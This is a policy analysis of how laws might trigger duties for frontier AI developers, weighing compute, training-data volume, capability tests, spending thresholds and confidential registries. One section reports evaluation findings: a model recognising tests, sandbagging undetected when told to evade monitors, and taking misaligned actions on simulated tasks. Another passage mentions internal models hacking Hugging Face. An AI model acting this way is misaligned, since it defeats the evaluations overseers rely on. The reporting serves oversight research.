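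Developers can reduce the delay by testing checkpoints during training. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the critical level were 80 points on some test, and models gained up to 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower. If gains rose to 25 points, it would have to be 55 or lower.

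OpenAI's announcement of August 7 shows that early testing can work, since the company tightened security 27 days before release. But by then it already had a model that might be Critical. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to assess during training, when some dangerous abilities are likely to appear. Duties that must apply from the first day of training therefore need some other trigger.

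### A low score is weak evidence of safety

When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, testers know it has the ability, but a failure doesn't rule the ability out. The model might have succeeded with better instructions, additional tools or more time to reason.

Capability tests can also miss tasks that a model completes only occasionally. If a model fails a task in 30 independent attempts, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 10 percent, because 0.9^30 is about 0.04. If the true rate is 5 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^100).

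Google tries to give its models the tools and computation that real users are likely to have, but other developers may do less. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 companies had rules for updating their policies, but only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full capabilities.

The usual reply is to add a safety margin and act when testers can't rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. A wider margin misses fewer dangerous models but places duties on a larger number of harmless ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that knowledgeable regulators could correct some of these mistakes by granting quick exemptions.

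A margin also requires a measurable threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds, and instead wants developers to make a "strong argument" for safety. Judging that argument would take a regulator more expertise than comparing a number with a limit.

### Benchmarks go out of date

A benchmark can no longer measure how far models' abilities extend once they reach the top score. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench had this problem and a second one, contamination. The benchmark uses published flaws, so the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data.

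OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test of 20 items is imprecise. If a model solves half of them, the 95 percent margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, which would be too wide for a law that set its threshold at 60 percent.

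A law that named a particular benchmark and score would soon be out of date. It could instead describe the dangerous ability and let the regulator choose the tests, though this would make coverage harder to predict. Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

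### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it detects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

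Apollo was testing behavior, where a model can look safe by behaving well. In a capability test, a model could look safe by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it found that the model could sandbag without detection. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag. Training inputs at least avoid this problem, since a model cannot change how much data or compute was used to train it.

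One response is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete the final step of each in a simulation. Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. The reduction was about 57 percent when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so awareness does not seem to explain the improvement. However, this check only detects awareness that a model writes down, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did.

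### Who should run the tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that capability triggers can discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring legal duties. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

Independent evaluators could help if there were enough of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Apollo, which has about 15 to 20 staff, had three days to test Astra. Evaluators also depend on companies for access to future models, which may discourage harsh findings. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

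Companies can also change the consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful company could let the least careful ones set the pace. Google similarly considers whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their commitments in the past two years.

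These are mainly objections to voluntary frameworks. A law could require testing, let someone other than the developer judge the results, and apply the same consequences to every company. Anthropic itself says that third parties would ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

### A capability index as a legal line

Using a broad index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), would avoid relying on any single benchmark. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Since late 2024, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. If the best model scored 160, a one-year rule based on the ECI would cover models scoring 146 or more. If progress slowed to 6 points a year, the threshold would rise to 154, and the rule could stop covering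 models that were just as dangerous as before.

A fixed score would avoid that problem, but someone would have to choose the benchmarks, replace old ones and keep scores comparable over time. Small differences in ECI scores are within the margin of error, so companies near the threshold could reasonably dispute their results. A general index would also miss narrow systems, such as biological models, that do poorly on general tests but may have dangerous skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for specific risks.

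Anthropic already uses overall capability in one of its triggers. Its threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold each year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth, or two years of progress in one. This is a useful warning sign for a company that can see its own research, but outsiders would struggle to establish why progress had accelerated.

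Article 51 of the EU's AI Act allows benchmarks and other technical tools to place a model in the stricter tier, but the Act names no benchmark and sets no score. The Commission can add benchmarks through delegated acts. The code of practice has further requirements for models already in the tier. Brundage and colleagues report that companies that sign it must obtain independent evaluations, provided they can find qualified assessors. Those evaluations help the AI Office judge the risks of a covered model, but developers still can't know in advance what score would bring a new model into the stricter tier.

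Regulators could also use an index to adjust an input threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global system for halting very large training runs. They reject tests as the main trigger because tests cannot find dangers that nobody has thought of, but they would use broad tests to recalibrate a compute threshold. For example, if a new model needed only 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match one that had used 10^26, regulators could lower the threshold to 4 × 10^25 minus a safety margin.

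### Triggers based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to financial regulation, where regulators supervise large banks as institutions because the banks' products change quickly.

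Some serious risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or let a malicious employee sabotage its safety systems. It might also run dozens of small models that are more dangerous together than any of them is alone. A rule that applies to the whole company can cover these risks. It also spares regulators from deciding when an update counts as a new model, since the company could report on its models and precautions at regular intervals.

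Spending also changes more slowly than training methods do, and a high threshold exempts startups. Research spending would cover a well-funded company that had not yet sold anything, unlike revenue, which California uses as part of its test. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious, because only five to ten US companies develop frontier systems.

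The main objection is that a small company can build a risky model. A final training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so $1 billion would pay for more than 140 of them. A company that spent $50 million a year would be far below the threshold but could still afford several. Distillation would let it build more capable models for less money. The sample rule would also not cover narrow biological models, even if their developers spent billions, because it covers only research aimed at models with broad intellectual abilities.

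Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this objection. They argue that frontier companies will pose distinctive risks even if dangerous abilities spread, so rules for those companies will still be necessary. They admit that they have no very good answer for risky models from other developers, but they suggest separate rules if only a few companies are involved, and large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

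Their sample rule also refers to models developed on "extensive, diverse datasets" but, like the US laws, gives no minimum dataset size. A company's accounts are easier to verify than its token count, though they may not separate AI research from other spending.

### A two-stage design

The weaknesses of tests and input measures are different enough that a law could use both:

1. Before training, a developer checks whether it exceeds a simple threshold, such as an amount of compute or annual spending. If so, it notifies the regulator and applies basic security.
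2. The developer tests the model during training and before release, and independent evaluators check the results.
3. If the tests rule out dangerous abilities by a safe margin, the regulator lifts any further duties until the model changes substantially.
4. If they do not, stricter duties apply, such as stronger security, monitoring or limits on release.

This design removes much of developers' incentive to avoid looking for danger, because the duty to test does not depend on what the tests find. It also provides some protection before results are available.

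Google does something similar internally. After post-training a new version of a model, it looks at features such as the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores to decide whether to do a full assessment. It sometimes applies the same check to models behind the frontier. Its published examples of these features do not include the amount of training data.

The second stage cannot find a dangerous model that the first stage does not select for testing. If the first stage selects 60 percent of dangerous models and the tests detect 90 percent of those, the system finds only 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. Even perfect tests would raise this only to 60 percent. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to miss very few dangerous models, even if that means testing many harmless ones.

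### Data volume as the first stage

The 12 models compared earlier give a rough idea of how data volume would perform. Five of them have an ECI of at least 135. The table is based on the assumptions that the second-stage tests work perfectly and that, of the companies in the sample, only Meta, Google and Alibaba spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| First-stage threshold | Models tested | Capable models found | Unnecessary tests |
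|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens | 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| 14.5 trillion tokens | 11 | 5 of 5 | 6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 | 5 of 5 | 4 |
| $1 billion in research spending | 7 | 1 of 5 | 6 |

A token threshold low enough to catch all five capable models would require testing every model except Gemma 3 27B. A compute threshold could catch the same five with two fewer tests. A regulator could not have chosen either threshold without knowing the models' scores. The spending threshold catches only one of the five, but the sample is a poor test of that threshold because it leaves out its main target, the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

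A low token threshold would cause more problems outside this sample. It would require tests of small models trained on a lot of text, such as Qwen3-1.7B, while a larger and more capable model trained on less text might never reach the second stage.

Compute also becomes a weaker first-stage measure when progress comes from sources other than larger pretraining runs, as Caputo argues. A law could therefore require tests from any developer that exceeds either a compute or a spending threshold. The spending threshold would cover large companies that train efficiently, and the compute threshold would cover smaller companies with large training runs. Neither would reliably cover a small company that distills a strong model, and a token threshold would not either.

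## What use could regulators still make of data volume?

Data volume is more useful to regulators when developers report it in confidence than when it triggers legal duties. Regulators can use it with a model's size to help check a developer's claims about training compute. Adding a data threshold to a compute threshold would do little. Researchers who want governance to center on data mostly care about what the data contains, where it comes from and which models use it.

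### An entry in a confidential registry

A model registry is a government database of basic facts about AI models, similar to the one in which drug makers list their products with the US Food and Drug Administration. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries for frontier models. Developers would register a model before its public release and review the entry twice a year. They would report the number of training tokens to within 5 percent, training compute to within 10 percent, and the types of data used. They would not initially have to name their data sources, because McKernon and colleagues expect AI companies to resist this strongly enough that it could delay the registry.

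The 5 percent margin would mean little without a standard way of counting, since the choice of tokenizer alone can change a count by nearly 60 percent. Open Future (2024), a European digital policy group, suggested that developers report their tokenization method and the size of their data in gigabytes along with the token count. A regulator could then compare the figures, and a developer who reported 15 trillion tokens of English text but only 30 terabytes, less than half the expected size, would need to explain the difference.

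McKernon and colleagues also use data volume to decide when an updated model needs a complete new entry. They would require one if training data increased by 20 percent over the previous maximum in the same model family, for example from 15 trillion to 18 trillion tokens. Distillation adds too few tokens to meet this condition, however much it improves the model. They would also require a new entry after a large rise in a dangerous capability, but they acknowledge that reliable tests for this did not yet exist in 2024.

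A registry of token counts, compute and test results would let regulators find out how well data volume predicts risk. It would include closed models, which public comparisons have to leave out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as adjust its value, and they would need this kind of evidence to do so.

The proposed registry would still miss models that a company uses or tests only internally, such as the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU's arrangements are narrower because the AI Office can request token counts but has no standing database of them. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, it has to state a legal basis and a purpose for each request.

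### Checking a developer's compute figure

A regulator who knows a model's parameter count (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D) can estimate its training compute (C) using C ≈ 6ND. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so N must be the number of parameters active for each token.

Suppose a developer reports a model with 800 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 40 trillion training tokens. It also reports training compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The regulator could check the report as follows:

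1. Calculate the expected compute: 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. Compare the two figures. The reported compute is 25 percent lower than expected, and the threshold falls between them.
3. Ask the developer to explain. It might answer that it prepared 40 trillion tokens but stopped training after 30 trillion, which would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP.
4. Check this answer against the training logs.

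Mistakenly using total parameters instead of active parameters would give 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 16 times too high. The same mistake would put DeepSeek-V3 at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold, when the correct figure is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A gap between reported and expected compute can have many innocent causes:

| Reported compute | Possible reason |
|---|---|
| Higher than expected | The token count covers unique tokens, but the model trained on some of them several times |
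| Higher than expected | The compute total includes post-training or the generation of synthetic data |
| Higher than expected | The training texts were long, so relating tokens to one another took extra computation that 6ND leaves out |
| Higher than expected | The estimate comes from chip records, and the chips repeated some work to save memory or recover from a crash |
| Lower than expected | The developer ended the run early or skipped some of the prepared data |
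| Lower than expected | The developer kept some parameters fixed during part of the training |
| Lower than expected | A small separate component processed some of the tokens, such as those from images |

Because the EU's compute totals cover more than pretraining, a regulator would need separate figures for each stage.

The check works only if the compute figure has a separate source. If the developer used the architecture-based method that the EU allows, repeating the calculation would reveal arithmetic errors but not a false token count. The regulator would need an estimate based on chip records, preferably from a cloud provider.

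Honestly reported figures can still be inconsistent. If a developer overstates tokens by 5 percent and active parameters by 10 percent, and understates compute by 10 percent, the compute expected from the reported token and parameter counts will exceed the reported compute by about 28 percent (1.05 × 1.10 / 0.90 ≈ 1.28). Each error is within the margins that McKernon and colleagues suggest, if their margin for total parameters also applies to active ones. Regulators can therefore use the check to detect a twofold understatement of compute, but not to determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

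Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the rough size of a data set could help outsiders estimate a model's environmental impact. But they note that developers train many versions and may release only the last, so an estimate based only on the model the developer reports would miss much of the computation.

### One factor in a case-by-case decision

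A regulator that assesses models individually, as the European Commission can under Annex XIII, does not need an exact token threshold. It can ask how the developer counted tokens and allow for an unusual tokenizer or many passes over the same data.

The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. A regulator who has already considered a model's size and compute would learn little from its token count, because it can be estimated from those two figures. Citing the large data set as another reason for designation would make the case look stronger than it is.

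A high number of training tokens per parameter can still suggest that the developer wanted a small model that is cheap to run. A model's size and running cost affect how widely it might spread but do not show that it is dangerous.

Data quality would be more informative than volume, but it is harder to assess. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that quality drives performance and risk more than volume does. It recommends compute as the proxy for now, partly because developers must already track it for other purposes. A regulator with access to the data could train small models on samples from different data sets and compare the models' scores, as FineWeb's creators did. That would measure how well models learn general skills from the data, but not whether they learn dangerous ones.

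### Joining data to compute with "and" or "or"

In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 are risky and 80 are harmless. A compute threshold covers 14 risky models and 16 harmless ones. A data threshold covers 12 risky models and 32 harmless ones. Ten risky models and eight harmless ones exceed both thresholds.

| Rule | Risky models covered | Risky models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
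| Compute alone | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| Data alone | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Compute and data | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Compute or data | 16 | 4 | 40 |

An "and" rule can never cover a risky model that the compute threshold misses, because every model it covers must exceed that threshold too. An "or" rule covers every model above the compute threshold, risky or harmless, and may add more of both. In this example, it finds two more risky models than compute alone, but regulators must also examine 24 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a risky model is at least 12 times as bad as examining a harmless one.

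An "or" rule therefore suits light duties such as registration, and McKernon and colleagues use one for their registry. In their example, developers would have to register a model that meets any of four conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, or 100 trillion.
- It has at least 10^12 active parameters, or one trillion.
- Its training used at least 10^23 FLOP, and either the data related mainly to a hazardous field or the model has been shown to make dangerous work in that field easier.

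They chose these numbers to exclude every model released before 2024. The token condition would not cover any of the 12 models compared earlier, since the largest of those training sets contained 40 trillion tokens. But it could become important if data sets keep growing. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens reaches 10^26 FLOP only if it has at least 10^26 / (6 × 10^14), or about 167 billion, active parameters. Only one of the 12 models is that large. If the other 11 were trained on 100 trillion tokens, their developers would have to register them because of their data, even though their compute would be below the threshold. The same would be true of a model with 3 billion parameters, which would use only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

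An "and" rule can work well when its second condition measures something other than scale. The EU's guidelines on general-purpose models, for example, combine a compute threshold with conditions on what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the guidelines exclude models that exceed the threshold but only forecast the weather or transcribe speech. Such conditions exclude models the law was not meant to cover, whereas a token threshold would mostly measure scale again.

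### A threshold on hazardous data

The fourth condition in the registry proposal depends on the type of data, but its threshold is set in compute. A threshold on hazardous data would instead count only the hazardous material. It could, for example, be set at 100 million tokens about dangerous viruses. Regulators would need a legal list of hazardous subjects, a reliable way to recognize text about them, and access to the data.

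Recognizing hazardous text is especially hard in a general corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless token in every 1,000 would flag about 15 billion harmless tokens, 150 times the threshold. Databases of biological sequences are easier to sort because their entries usually name the organism each sequence came from.

Choosing the number would also be hard. In experiments with models trained on filtered data, one team restored the missing knowledge with about 100,000 tokens, while another team's models resisted up to about 300 million. Gupta and colleagues add that models are especially likely to memorize unusual or duplicated items, so a few hazardous documents can remain dangerous however much ordinary text a developer adds.

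EU chemicals law combines a volume threshold with controls on specific hazards. McKernon and colleagues explain that companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, while substances of high concern need special authorization. But the law applies the one-tonne threshold to each substance separately, whereas a total token count adds together poems, computer code and virology papers. The nearest equivalent to the authorization rule would be to control access to particular data, whatever the amount.

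### The argument for governing data

Gupta and colleagues argue that risk comes from combining a model with particular data and using it for a particular purpose, not from the model alone. They distinguish two ways this can cause harm. In retrieval, the model returns a sensitive item from its data, such as a credit card number. In derivation, it combines separate pieces of information into something new, for instance by turning a description of a software flaw into code that exploits it.

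Both can involve data that a model receives only after training. If a company connects a model to a database of confidential records, the model gains access to sensitive information while its training token count stays the same. A rule limited to training data would miss this change, however precisely regulators measured volume.

Data set size plays a smaller part in the argument. Gupta and colleagues cite scaling laws as evidence that size matters. They suggest that a model first needs enough parameters to become fluent, and that after this, better data improves its accuracy more than adding parameters does. They propose plotting fluency against accuracy for each task to help a developer decide whether to shrink a risky model or remove some of its data. This method was still under development in 2024. They also admit it is unclear what counts as a "data point".

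One of their thought experiments shows why content matters more. A model with trillions of parameters, trained only on Shakespeare, might never be able to reason about designing chemical weapons. Training it on a thousand copies of the plays would increase the number of tokens but not teach it chemistry. For material such as classified documents and personal information, they would build on existing laws, which mostly restrict data by its content.

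Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, look for ways to reduce risk throughout the data supply chain. They develop five proposals:

- **Canary tokens:** Data producers insert unique strings into their data. A model that later reproduces one has probably trained on that data.
- **Filtering:** Developers remove harmful material before training.
- **Reporting:** Developers and data vendors disclose facts about their data sets.
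- **Security:** Companies protect valuable data sets, and the methods for generating them, from theft.
- **Customer checks:** Data vendors verify who is buying from them.

Only the reporting proposal calls for measuring data volume, which would be one of several items that companies report. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that data is difficult to control because it is easy to copy and share. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy warn that synthetic data could weaken both data and compute governance.

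Later proposals still focus on the data's content and origin. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) proposes that an organization file a card with its regulator showing how much weight it gives each category of data and documenting the data's sources and processing. The regulator would limit those weights, much as financial regulators limit portfolio risk. This would require measuring each category's share, but a larger total volume of data would not by itself bring stricter rules.

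*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws on work by Gupta and colleagues to argue that governments should regulate data before they regulate models, by deciding which data developers may collect and use for training, and for what purposes. The paper notes that China already requires training data to come from lawful sources. But it accepts that data is hard to police, and it proposes using compute to detect large-scale training. Regulators can tell from compute that training took place but not which data the developer used, so they would need to oversee both compute and data.

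### What data reporting would cost

Companies object most strongly to revealing trade secrets. The main test of that objection is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, the California law that requires public summaries of training data. The company argues that its data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

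In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement of California's AI training data law against xAI while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found xAI's trade secret claim too abstract. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the judge did not rule that the law was constitutional. On November 18, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse the decision. The appeals court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

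The case has little bearing on exact token counts because AB 2013 lets developers give ranges. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries, which makes it harder to argue that compliance must reveal secrets. An exact count could reveal more, because a competitor who knew that a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could calculate that it had about 50 billion active parameters.

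Reporting only to the regulator would reduce this risk, and Sokhansanj notes that other AI laws may take that approach. But outside researchers could not then examine the figures. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues in its brief in the appeal that the public needs more information about AI systems and that large companies now control access to it.

Developers of open models face different burdens. Those who publish their training data have few secrets to protect, and anyone can recount their tokens. But a small team that combines dozens of public data sets may have no staff to prepare detailed filings, and publishing the data makes it easier for copyright holders to sue. A registry could reduce the paperwork by accepting a link to a fixed version of a published data set.

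Shen and colleagues warn that disclosure rules can burden small companies without changing how large ones behave. They point out that disclosing data under AB 2013 can increase a company's risk of copyright or privacy lawsuits, while the civil penalty for breaking the law is at most $2,500 per violation. A company might reasonably decide that not complying is cheaper. The EU's far larger fines give companies a much stronger incentive to comply.

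Developers would also tend to choose whichever counting method suits them. They would prefer a low count if a higher one brought stricter duties, but might report too much if the law punished only omissions. Shen and colleagues describe a similar effect after the United States required food labels to list sesame. More products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little.

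Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for several counts with fixed definitions, such as unique tokens, tokens seen at each stage and the size of the text in bytes. Developers would have less reason to distort these figures if no duty depended directly on them. Regulators would still need to check some reports. When the FDA tested random samples of food in 1994, 48 percent of the products had inaccurate figures for vitamins A and C. Shen and colleagues report that US food regulators nevertheless stopped using random sampling to verify labels.
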